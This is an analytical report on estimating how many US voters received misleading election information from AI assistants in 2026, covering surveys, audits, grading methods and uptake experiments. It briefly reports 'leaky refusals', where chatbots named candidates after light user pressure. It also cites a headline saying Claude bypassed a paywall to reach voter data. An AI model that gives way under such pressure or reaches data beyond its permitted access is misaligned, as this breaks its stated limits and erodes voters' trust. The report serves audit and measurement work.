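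All four figures are shares of adults, which is easy to get wrong. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), 42% of adults, or 86% of chatbot users, search for information with chatbots. NPR and the Ohio broadcaster WHIO both misreported the 42% as a share of users. Multiplying it by 49%, the share of adults who use chatbots, then gives 56 million people, about half the correct figure of 113 million.

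Small differences in survey wording also change the estimate. KFF, a health research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May. It found that 29% used AI tools or chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024, WHIO reports. Only 20% told Pew Research Center that they ever get medical advice from a chatbot, even though this group should be larger than the group of monthly users. KFF asked about a wider range of tools and about information as well as advice, which probably explains most of the gap of 24 million people.

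A summary can omit the wording of a survey question. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership, announced that daily use of AI chatbots had risen from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, but its questionnaire asked how often people get information *about the government* from each source. Daily use for any purpose was 24% in the February survey.

People also misremember what they did, and a question about whether they "ever" do something doesn't specify a time period. A question about the past four weeks would fit the formula better. All of these surveys leave out children, so a threat model for homework or teenage mental health would need other data.

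| What people reported | Share of US adults | Millions | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 49% | 132 | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults |
| Search for information with chatbots | 42% | 113 | Same |
| Get medical advice from chatbots | 20% | 54 | Same |
| Get news from chatbots | 13% | 35 | Same |
| Read AI search summaries | 60% | 162 | Same |
| Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% | 78 | 7–31 May, 2,480 adults |
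| Get information about the government from chatbots daily | 11% | 30 | 29 July–10 August, 1,036 adults |
| Get it from AI search results daily | 15% | 41 | Same |
| Use chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% | 22 | 12–18 October, 5,273 adults |

### Usage logs

Logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on memory. In October Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Claude bypassed paywall to access Georgia voter data* reports that about 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting was more than 5% on Election Day. Some of those users were probably asking who had won, which is outside the midterm question.

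The 0.51% of conversations can't be compared directly with the 8% of adults who told Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for election information. Suppose each Claude user has 30 conversations a month. If conversations about the election are spread at random, 1 − 0.9949³⁰, or 14%, of users have at least one. If the users who care about the election have three each, only 5% of users do. About half of adults use chatbots, so 8% of adults is about 16% of chatbot users, and the log and the survey may be quite consistent.

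Only 6% of US adults use Claude, and they may differ from ChatGPT's users in age, education or interest in politics. Anthropic also decides how to sort conversations into topics and which results to publish. An analyst could use the logs to see how interest in a topic changed over time, but should be wary of using them to estimate how many people are exposed.

### Summaries that nobody asked for

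Someone who types "voter registration deadline" into Google may get an AI summary above the links without wanting one. In the February survey, 60% of adults said they read such summaries, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure. The unsure group is about 27 million people, which is more than the number who said in October that they were using chatbots for election information.

ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, notes that only a small proportion of voters "knowingly" turn to chatbots for information about politics. In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. But in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), Caucus AI expected a much larger part of the electorate to encounter AI-generated political information through Google's search summaries. People may also read only the summary. An earlier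 Pew Research Center study, described in Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, found that people clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when a summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did.

An analyst can estimate passive exposure by multiplying three shares. If 30% of adults search for voting rules during the period, a summary appears for half of them, and 60% of those people read it, then 9% of adults (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6), or about 24 million people, are exposed. Only the 60% comes from a survey, and it may be too high because people who ever read summaries do not read every one. An auditor could measure how often summaries appear by running typical searches from different states. The share of adults who search is harder to find without the search companies' help.

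Some people who read a summary also ask a chatbot. If 9% of adults read a summary, 3.2% ask a chatbot about voting, and half of those who ask a chatbot also read a summary, the two groups together make up 9 + 3.2 − 1.6, or 10.6%, of adults. Adding the two percentages without subtracting the overlap would count about 4 million people twice.

### Eight per cent or forty per cent

Two surveys gave very different estimates of how many people used AI for information about the midterms. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults from 12 to 18 October and found that 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections. Of those, 40% were looking for information on registration, polling places or voting by mail. AFP reports that a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan civic organisation, found that two in five Americans had used AI tools to search for election information.

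| | Pew Research Center | National Conference on Citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents reported | They "are using" chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | They "had used AI tools" to search for election information |
| Sample | 5,273 adults | Not given in the press accounts |
| Period | 12–18 October | Reported shortly before the vote |
| Share of adults | 8% | 40% |
| Number of adults | 22 million | 108 million |
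| Number asking about how to vote | 9 million | 43 million, if the same 40% of them asked about it |

Sampling error cannot explain this. If the October survey was about as precise as the February one, sampling error puts the 8% between roughly 7% and 9%. The number of people asking about how to vote is less certain, because it is based on only about 420 people's answers, but it is probably between 7 and 10 million.

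The wording of the questions probably explains much more. "AI tools" can include the summaries in a search engine, which 60% of adults read. The National Conference on Citizenship also appears to have asked about a list of tasks, since Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين* describes the 40% as people who had used AI for at least one election task. People who are given a list remember things they would otherwise forget, and they have more chances to say yes.

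The samples may also differ. Pew Research Center interviews some people by telephone, which helps it reach adults who are rarely online and unlikely to use chatbots. If the National Conference on Citizenship recruited respondents only online, its sample would lean towards people who use AI.

The later survey could also have caught a late rush of interest. Lebanon24 reports that in two weeks, use for at least one task rose from 28% to 40% and the share researching candidates rose from 14% to 25%. A rise of 12 points is about 32 million people, which seems a lot for so short a time, though Anthropic's logs also show a sharp increase close to the vote. But if the 8% had grown in the same proportion as use for at least one task, it would have reached only 11%.

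Other surveys produced figures in between. The poll in May found that 15% of registered voters planned to ask chatbots. A study by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation found that 20% used AI for political issues, elections and voting, according to Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială*.

People's plans to use chatbots for voting advice are a poor guide to how many will do so. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that before the UK's local elections in May 2026, one in seven voters was open to using chatbots to decide how to vote, but just under 5% had done so. In the Netherlands, one in ten citizens planned to use chatbot voting advice in the October 2025 parliamentary election. The closest US figure is from the October survey, where 40% of the 8%, or about 3%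 of adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote.

The 8% is the better figure for chatbots alone, because the sample is large and Pew Research Center has published its questions and methods. The 40% is more useful as a rough upper limit on the use of all AI tools, including search summaries. The midterm question covers anyone who asked an assistant how to vote or saw its answer, so a careful estimate should run from about 9 million to 43 million adults. Nearly a tenth of US adults cannot vote, mostly because they are not citizens. If they use AI as much as other adults, removing them leaves about 8 million to 40 million people.

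### How many questions each person asks

An analyst should choose k, the number of questions per person, by counting separate facts rather than messages. A voter who asks for the registration deadline, the polling place and the identification rules in one message has a k of 3. Asking for the same deadline twice adds little, because the second answer will often repeat any mistake in the first.

People who used chatbots for the midterms chose, on average, about three of the five kinds of election information that Pew Research Center listed, since the five shares add up to 292%. How to vote was one of the five, though it covered registration, polling places and voting by mail. A k of 2 questions, with a range from 1 to 5, therefore seems reasonable for the midterm question. Someone who asks about health every month has a k of at least 12 in a year. If the error rate is 5% and errors are independent,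 the chance of at least one misleading answer is about 10% for two questions and 46% for twelve.

Some people use chatbots far more than others. Of the 2,605 chatbot users in the February survey by Pew Research Center, 8% said they used them almost constantly, 25% more than once a day, 16% about once a day, 20% a few times a week and 31% less often. If these answers mean 20, 4 and 1 conversations a day for the first three groups, and 3 and 1 a week for the other two, the heaviest third of users have about 90% of all conversations. Logs therefore mostly reflect these heavy users, while surveys give every user equal weight.

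Some people also use chatbots heavily for election questions. Mediafax reports that a West Virginia man told NPR he had talked to ChatGPT for hours to decide how to vote. In a Yale study of about 2,500 people who already used chatbots at least weekly, 36% asked for help choosing candidates. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026) cautions that this share does not apply to all voters. The Yale study is more useful for showing that conversations can run to many turns, with the chatbot also asking questions.

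Using the average k overstates the number of people who get a misleading answer. Suppose nine people ask one question each and a tenth asks 21, so that the average is 3. With an error rate of 5%, a k of 3 gives each person a 14.3% chance of at least one misleading answer. But nine of them have a 5% chance and the heavy user has a 66% chance, for an average of 11.1%. The overestimate arises because a person who is misled five times still counts as one misled user. Calculating light and heavy users separately gives a better estimate.

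### Who is more exposed

Young adults are much more likely than older adults to use chatbots. Search Engine Journal reports that 66% of adults aged 18 to 29 use them, compared with 61% at 30 to 49, 42% at 50 to 64 and 23% at 65 and over. In the October survey, 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of those aged 50 and over used chatbots for election information. The gap may be narrower for occasional use. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that in a March survey of 1,000 adults, 47% of those aged 30 to 49 never used chatbots for political information, compared with 65% of those aged 65 and over.

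Since older people vote more, exposure is lower among voters than among all adults. An analyst should still count everyone who is eligible to vote. Restricting the estimate to people who voted would leave out anyone who stayed at home because of a wrong answer from an assistant.

Language affects both exposure and accuracy. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that ISD put 2,400 questions about voting in ten states to six models and found an average difference of 16% between English and Spanish on some general questions. None of the surveys above gives the share of Spanish speakers who ask chatbots about voting. The May poll found that voters of colour and young voters were the most likely to plan to ask, but this is only a rough substitute for data on Spanish speakers.

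Vulnerable people, who would lose more from a wrong answer, may also ask more often. In the February survey, 10% of adults (about 27 million people) said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% (about 11 million) for companionship. For elections, first-time voters and people who have just moved have the most reason to ask. Some voters told NPR they use AI because the decline of local newspapers has left them with few other ways to learn about minor races. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races.

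Those are also subjects on which reliable text is scarce, so the people who ask most may get the worst answers. If so, multiplying the average rate of asking by the average error rate gives too low a result. Suppose that a tenth of a population of one million are new voters. Of these, 20% ask an assistant one question each, and 15% of the answers are misleading. Among everyone else, 2% ask one question each, and 4% of the answers are misleading. Calculating each group separately gives 3,000 misleading answers to new voters and 720 to the rest, a total of 3,720. Averaged over the whole population, the share who ask is 3.8% and the error rate is 5.1%, and multiplying these gives only about 1,940 misleading answers. Analysts can avoid this mistake if audits report error rates separately by language, state and type of question.

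## Measuring how often answers mislead

Published error rates for assistants' answers about the 2026 midterms run from zero to nearly 40%. These rates come from audits, in which auditors put a set of questions to assistants and grade the answers. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the auditors asked different questions, tested different products and counted different things as errors. To estimate the error rate e, an analyst needs an audit that resembles what real users ask and see, or must adjust the results of a less realistic one.

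### The midterm audits

Five organisations published audits relevant to the midterms. The States United Democracy Center ran two rounds, in autumn 2025 and early 2026. Innovating for the Public Good had the consultancy Dewey Square Group test seven products, and NPR reported the October results.

Forum AI published two studies. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes the first, from May. AFP described the second just before the vote. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP did not give the number of questions or the scoring method.

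*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested six models in English and Spanish with 20 questions for each of ten states, for a total of 2,400 answers. Of the 20 questions, 15 were ordinary and five were adversarial, meaning they were built to lead the model towards a false or disputed claim. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that The Washington Post asked chatbots for 3,000 voter guides.

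| Audit | Sample | Systems | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, September–October 2025 | 497 answers to three questions in six states | ChatGPT, Google AI Overview | Any checkable claim that was wrong | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
| States United, January–February 2026 | 402 responses, mostly about three states | Same | Same | 0% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | More than 3,100 questions on many news topics | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% of election answers |
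| ISD, June 2026 | 900 ordinary answers in each language, ten states | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Same | Same | Same | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% in English, 45% in Spanish |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Not given in the press accounts | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google AI Mode, Google AI Overviews | Outdated or inaccurate answers on voting logistics | 13.9% |
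| Same | Same | Same | Errors that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Washington Post, October 2026 | 3,000 voter guides | Six chatbots | No congressional district found for an exact address | 48% |
| Same | Guides that named a district | Same | Wrong district | 22% |
| Forum AI, autumn 2026 | Not given in the press accounts | Eight models | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

NPR's wording leaves some doubt, but the 5.9% almost certainly refers to the logistics answers alone, not to all answers. The errors it counts could make someone miss a deadline or vote on the wrong day, so they should be a subset of the 13.9% of logistics answers that were outdated or inaccurate. Voting rules were one of six topics in the audit. If they made up a sixth of the questions, the faulty logistics answers would be only 2.3% of all answers, too few to contain 5.9%. The 5.9% could refer to all answers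 only if at least 42% of the questions were about logistics.

### Drawing the questions

The ideal sample is a random draw from the questions voters type, but only the companies have those, so auditors use substitutes. Innovating for the Public Good used real voter questions, and de la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials. The States United researchers wrote a short list of basic questions, such as how to register in a given state.

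Difficult questions raise the error rate. ISD picked its ten states partly because they had recently changed their rules or were fighting over them in court, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn against treating the results as a national estimate. An analyst can correct for this by weighting each type of question by how often voters ask it. Suppose a fifth of voters' questions are about recently changed rules, on which 15% of answers mislead, and the rest are about settled rules, on which 3% do. The overall rate is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 3% = 5.4%, whereas an auditor who tested only the changed rules would report 15%.

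In Arizona, voters whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after the 2026 election to confirm it. The limit used to be five business days, and every model except Gemini gave that old limit in at least one language. A voter who checked one of these five companies' models against another could easily have found that they agreed on the wrong deadline.

The wording of a question also affects how often answers mislead. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials will still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When ISD asked directly about the number, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the fallback. An audit that asked only narrow questions would miss this failure, which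 affects voters who don't know the rule exists and so can only ask the broad question.

### Ordinary and adversarial questions

Adversarial questions don't always produce more failures than ordinary ones, although companies often object that auditors set out to trick their products. The two kinds of question measure different things. In ISD's test, the models refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers and affirmed it in 4 of 300. The same models gave outdated or inaccurate answers to 12% of the ordinary questions.

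This is probably because journalists had already debunked most of the claims ISD chose. The models did worse on vaguer claims. Five of the six failed in at least one language to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Innovating for the Public Good also found that chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy sources when asked about attacks on a candidate.

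Results are worse when the auditor picks falsehoods that are still spreading. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites NewsGuard's finding that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The article calls this the products' "documented" misinformation rate, which makes it sound as if a third of all their answers are false.

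An analyst should measure the failure rate for each kind of question separately and weight it by how often people ask that kind. Suppose 2% of voters' questions concern a circulating falsehood. If the assistant fails on 35% of those and 6% of the rest, the combined failure rate is 0.02 × 35% + 0.98 × 6%, or about 6.6%. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds would give 20.5%. The failure rate on questions about falsehoods matters more during a breaking story such as the Talarico video, when the share of people asking about it can rise sharply for a few days.

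### Testing the product people use

Auditors often send questions through a developer interface (an API), which lets them collect thousands of answers automatically. But the API may leave out the system prompt, filters and election notices used in the public version.

In 2024, the AI Democracy Projects and Proof News had election officials, journalists and academics rate five models' answers to 26 voter questions, and the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the testers had used a developer model, and Google made a similar objection, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the companies' websites, but argued that chatbots and other services are built on those interfaces. Proof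 News also stated in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that the 130 answers were too small a sample to be representative.

Anthropic raised the same objection in 2026, and Innovating for the Public Good replied that its own comparison had found Claude's answers similar through both routes. This reply is better than the one from 2024 because it rests on a test. But the comparison was internal, and its value depends on its size. Suppose Claude gives wrong or outdated voting information a third of the time through the interface and 20% of the time on the website. An auditor would need about 180 answers through each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop from 13.9% to 10% would take about 1,100 per route. A comparison of a few dozen questions would probably find "comparable" results whether or not the two routes differed.

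ISD used the developer interface for every company except Meta, which doesn't offer comparable access. The researchers turned on web search to approximate what a typical voter would see. Searching probably helped, since only about a third of the answers without citations were complete. They also tested in June, before OpenAI's partnership with Democracy Works launched in the autumn. States United tested the free versions that people see and found fewer errors, but its questions were also easier, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the interface.

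Testing consumer products by hand is slow, and companies can make it difficult to automate. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a study of chatbots before the 2024 German state elections, reported that barriers to data access had greatly restricted the group's work on products other than Copilot. A reasonable compromise is to run the full audit through the API and repeat a random part of it on the website. The auditor can then publish both rates and use the difference to adjust the result for the whole sample.

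The average across products can also differ a lot from what the average user sees. On voting questions, Innovating for the Public Good found wrong or outdated information in one in three answers from Claude, one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. If each product got the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The simple average for Claude and ChatGPT is about 22%, but weighting by users gives about 13%, since 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 6% use Claude. GPT-5.5 also did best in ISD's test, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, compared with 71% across all six models. Headline averages therefore probably overstate the error rate for most chatbot users, though they may understate it for Claude users.

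### Deciding what counts as an error

Most of the gap between the published rates probably comes from definitions. Forum AI counts an answer as wrong if it contains at least one factual error, so a long answer has more chances to fail. If each claim has a probability q of being wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with c claims contains at least one error with probability

**1 − (1 − q)^c**

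A hypothetical model that gets 2% of its claims wrong would make at least one error in 5.9% of answers with 3 claims and 39.7% of answers with 25. The same model could therefore have a much higher error rate per answer simply by writing longer answers. Many of the extra errors would be in details the user never asked about. Forum AI also found hundreds of misattributed statements, which are serious errors but rarely affect whether someone can vote.

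Between 12% and 29% of the English answers ISD coded were misleading, depending on how many of the incomplete answers are counted. It rated 12% as outdated or inaccurate and another 16% as incomplete, which comes to 29% with rounding. De la Fuente and colleagues say that the 12% could meaningfully mislead voters. However, their coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that is correct at its core but could still lead a voter to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so some incomplete answers would also count as misleading under the definition used here.

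Omissions also explain most of the gap between English and Spanish. The share of complete and accurate answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, and incomplete or hedging answers accounted for about 64% of that difference. An audit that counted only false statements would find a much smaller gap.

Auditors need to count abstentions separately from wrong answers. Wilkins' article describes the Washington Post's findings as "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but the 48% is the share of cases in which chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address. They named the wrong district in 22% of the remaining cases, so about 11% of all attempts gave a wrong district, 41% gave the right one and 48% gave none. A wrong district is worse for voters than none, because they may study candidates who aren't on their ballot when they would otherwise only have to look the district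 up.

The grader also needs to read past the first line of each answer. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, all five declined at first, but four listed candidates after a little pressure. The researchers at Innovating for the Public Good call these "leaky refusals". Counting every answer that starts with "I can't" as an abstention would make a product look more cautious than it is.

### Grading the answers

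Before grading, ISD's researchers wrote a full reference answer to each ordinary question, using official sources and reports of recent court rulings. This matters because a confident answer with good links can look right even when it is wrong. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. In ISD's test, the number and type of citations had no clear relationship with accuracy, except that answers with no citations scored poorly.

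People grade slowly, so auditors often use another language model to grade answers. Forum AI graded the answers in its May study with its own AI model, built with advice from experts. ISD used a model to flag possible problems in the ordinary answers, but seven analysts made the final decisions. For the adversarial answers, a model did the grading and analysts checked 5%, or about 30 answers. They estimated the model's accuracy at 92% to 100%.

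Even an accurate grader can distort a low error rate. Let s be the share of misleading answers that the grader catches and f the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is then

**reported rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f**

Suppose that the true rate is 1%, the grader catches 90% of misleading answers, and it flags 5% of sound ones. It reports 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, and most of the answers it flags are fine. If people check a random sample of the grader's decisions, the auditor can estimate s and f and work backwards:

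**e = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)**

This problem distorts high rates less. With the same grader, a reported rate of 36% corresponds to a true rate of 36.5%. A grader that catches 90% of misleading answers would have to flag about a third of the sound ones to report 36% when the true rate is 6%. Bad grading alone is therefore unlikely to explain Forum AI's high figures, and differences in questions and definitions are more plausible explanations.

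A grader can also make the same mistakes as the models it tests. Five of ISD's six models gave Arizona's old deadline, so a model grading from memory might well have marked it correct. Giving the grader a reference answer written by a person removes most of this risk. Two people should also separately grade some of the same answers, because they will disagree about how serious an omission is. ISD's analysts reviewed 300 answers a second time for this reason.

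### Repeating questions and reporting an interval

A model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. ISD asked each question once per model and language, so its data cannot distinguish a model that always gets a deadline wrong from one that occasionally does. The difference matters because an error that appears every time is a common-cause failure.

Repeats are a poor way to make the overall rate more precise, however. If an auditor asks each question m times, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, then n answers are worth only

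**n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers that are worth about 182. Asking 1,000 different questions once each gives a far more precise average. An auditor with a fixed budget could ask many questions once and then repeat only those that produced an error, keeping the repeats out of the overall rate.

For an error rate p measured from n independent answers, an approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n). ISD found an error rate of 12% in 900 English answers, which gives an interval of 9.9% to 14.1%. But those answers came from six models responding to the same 150 questions, and the models tended to get the same questions wrong. Four of the questions account for at least 28 of the roughly 270 outdated or inaccurate answers in the two languages. If the correlation between the models' errors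 was 0.3, the 900 answers provide only as much information as 360 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 8.6% and 15.4%.

The 5.9% from Innovating for the Public Good needs an interval too, but NPR gives no sample size. The interval would be about 3.8% to 8.0% with 500 logistics answers, and about 1.3% to 10.5% with 100. Neither interval accounts for a poor choice of questions or a biased grader, which could easily matter more.

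### What a zero result can rule out

The States United researchers found no factual errors in their second round. That doesn't establish an error rate of zero, since a small sample can miss a rare fault by luck. If the true rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent answers is (1 − e)^n. An upper 95% limit is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%:

**e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

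The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 answers without an error, the limit is about 1%. An assistant that is wrong 1% of the time would get a perfect score on such a test about one time in twenty.

The second round collected 402 responses, which gives a limit of about 0.7%. But around 2 February, Google began replacing its written summaries for these election searches with lists of links, which make no claims that could be wrong. States United's published percentages imply that only about 241 responses contained written answers, 160 from ChatGPT and 81 from Google. Counting only these, the limit is 1.2% for both together, 1.9% for ChatGPT and 3.6% for Google.

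These figures still assume that the answers are independent, but the researchers asked the same questions repeatedly. Their list has only about 30 different questions once the states are filled in. If a product always answers a given question the same way, the 241 answers provide only as much information as about 30 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%. The real limit is between 1.2% and 9.5%, depending on how much the repeated answers varied, so the zero result does not clearly contradict the 5.9% found in October.

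The improvement since the first round is probably real. In 2025, about 7.6% of the 497 answers had errors, and at that rate, 241 independent answers would almost never all be correct. Even if only 30 were independent, the chance of no errors would be about 9%. Part of the improvement could come from the change of questions and states, since the later round left out North Carolina, Nevada and Wisconsin.

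States United also counted only false claims. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, but these omissions didn't count as errors. The group's researchers say that finding no false claims doesn't make the products ready to be a voter's main source. Even a 1% error rate would matter at national scale, because 9 million people asking two questions each would receive about 180,000 wrong answers. An auditor would need about 3,000 independent answers without an error to show that the rate was below 0.1%.

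### Audits of news and health answers

Audits on other subjects produce a similar spread for similar reasons. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, so an analyst who used 45% as e would overstate the rate of answers with major accuracy problems by more than a factor of two.

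The New York Times commissioned an analysis of Google's AI Overviews in early 2026. According to States United, between 37% and 56% of the answers cited sources that did not support them, depending on the model. An answer can be true even when its sources don't support it, so these figures, which States United calls error rates, are more relevant to whether users can check an answer. Someone who follows the link may find nothing that confirms or corrects the answer. The queries were general and did not focus on elections.

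Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools material from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and its publisher. The tools were wrong more than 60% of the time, according to The Next Web. Few people ask an assistant to do this, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get false information.

A more useful lesson from the news audits is that chatbots make more errors about recent events. In Forum AI's May study, they made errors on 44% of questions about breaking news and 26% of those about lasting subjects, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. Fact-checks seem to have corrected the chatbots on the Talarico video. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from multiple models before and after it wrote about the false claims, so an analyst shouldn't assume that chatbots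 will stop repeating a claim as soon as a correction is published.

A health audit in *BMJ Open* put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. It rated about half of the 250 answers problematic and about a fifth highly problematic. The results suggest that health deserves its own threat model, but they can't supply the error rate for that model, because many of the questions were written to draw out common medical misinformation and newer chatbot models have since replaced those tested.

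### An error rate for the midterm question

The 5.9% from Innovating for the Public Good is the best starting point for e, because it comes from October, covers voting logistics and counts only errors that could mislead. It is probably a little high, because most people use ChatGPT, which did better than average. One in ten of ChatGPT's logistics answers was wrong or outdated. If 42% of those could mislead, as in the audit as a whole (5.9/13.9), ChatGPT's rate of misleading answers is about 4%.

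A central value of 5%, with a range from 1% to 12%, therefore seems reasonable for English-speaking chatbot users. The low end is close to the limit from the States United test if its answers were independent, and the high end is ISD's rate in ten difficult states. For people who ask in Spanish, the range should extend to at least 18%. AI search summaries need a separate value because many more people read them, but the evidence for setting one is thin. The second round of the States United test included only 81 written summaries from Google, and NPR's account of the October audit gives no separate rate for summaries.

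## Estimating how many people believe a wrong answer

Someone who gets a wrong registration deadline from an assistant may believe it, doubt it, check it or already know the right date. The uptake u, the share of people given a misleading answer who believe it or act on it, is probably the least certain number in the estimate. None of the experiments below measured it for questions about voting. Some measured how often people go along with an assistant's wrong answers on other subjects, and others measured how far a persuasive assistant shifts opinions. Both kinds help narrow the range, as long as the analyst does not confuse them.

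### The ideal experiment

Researchers would recruit people who do not know some fact, such as their registration deadline, and randomly divide them into three groups. An assistant would give one group the correct answer and another a plausible wrong answer, while the third would look for the answer without an assistant. Everyone could search the web or ask a friend. The researchers would ask everyone for the answer the next day and again some weeks later.

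Suppose that the next day 55% of the wrong-answer group give the wrong date, compared with 15% of the group without an assistant and 4% of the correct-answer group. The uptake is 55%, but 15% would have believed the wrong date anyway, so the wrong answer misled a further 40%. An analyst can put 55% into the formula and subtract the 15% baseline, or put in 40% and subtract nothing. Subtracting the baseline from 40% would remove it twice. The correct-answer group helps estimate the assistant's benefits, since a correct answer cut the share giving the wrong date from 15% to 4%.

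With 1,000 people in each group, the 40-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the experiment would not need to be very large. Running it ethically would be harder, because researchers cannot leave people believing a false deadline for weeks before a real election, and correcting it after the first test would spoil the second. They could use an invented election or a past one in another state, though participants would then have less reason to care about the answer.

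### Following a wrong answer

The closest study to this experiment is *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), which gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it. The chatbot, built on GPT-4.1, answered a random three of the questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. For example, one question asked which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil, and the chatbot answered either Colombia (correct) or Venezuela (incorrect). Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, while others got a warm one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!"

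The regression coefficients in the paper imply that a typical participant chose the chatbot's wrong answer about 35% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 53% with the warm one. These are estimates of u for difficult trivia when the web is easy to access. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the baseline is unknown. It may be substantial, because the researchers used the most common wrong answer in search results, which some people would have found for themselves. They also did not retest anyone later.

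The true figure for ordinary users could be higher or lower. It could be higher because the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, which probably removed some of the most trusting participants. They also listed four options and put a web search button below each answer, both reminders that the chatbot might be wrong, whereas a voter who asks for a deadline sees one date and no alternatives. The figure could be lower because the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so checking helped less than it would for a date on an official website. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate.

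People who trusted chatbots more were much more likely to accept a wrong answer. With the neutral chatbot, the coefficients imply an acceptance rate of about 53% for people whose trust was one standard deviation above average and 21% for those one standard deviation below. But participants rated their trust after the quiz, so some may have given a low rating because they had caught the chatbot in a mistake.

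Checking was largely habitual. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it, so an analyst shouldn't assume that wrong answers attract extra checks. These results also support using one value of u per person in the formula, since someone who never checks will probably believe a second wrong answer as readily as the first.

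The main health experiment here, Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, measured the credibility of a chatbot rather than belief in its claims. It gave 477 people false health information from a chatbot presented as a new AI assistant. Each person sent one prompt and then rated the chatbot's credibility. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State University's account of the study, reports that one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

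Liao and Sundar randomly varied how conversational the assistant was and what help it offered with checking. People got no help, a warning icon, a verification button they had to click, or one they could ignore. They found the more conversational assistant more credible, apparently because it made them less inclined to think of machines as mechanical and lacking judgement. Clicking a button reduced trust, but the icon alone did not. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked the information when they had the option.

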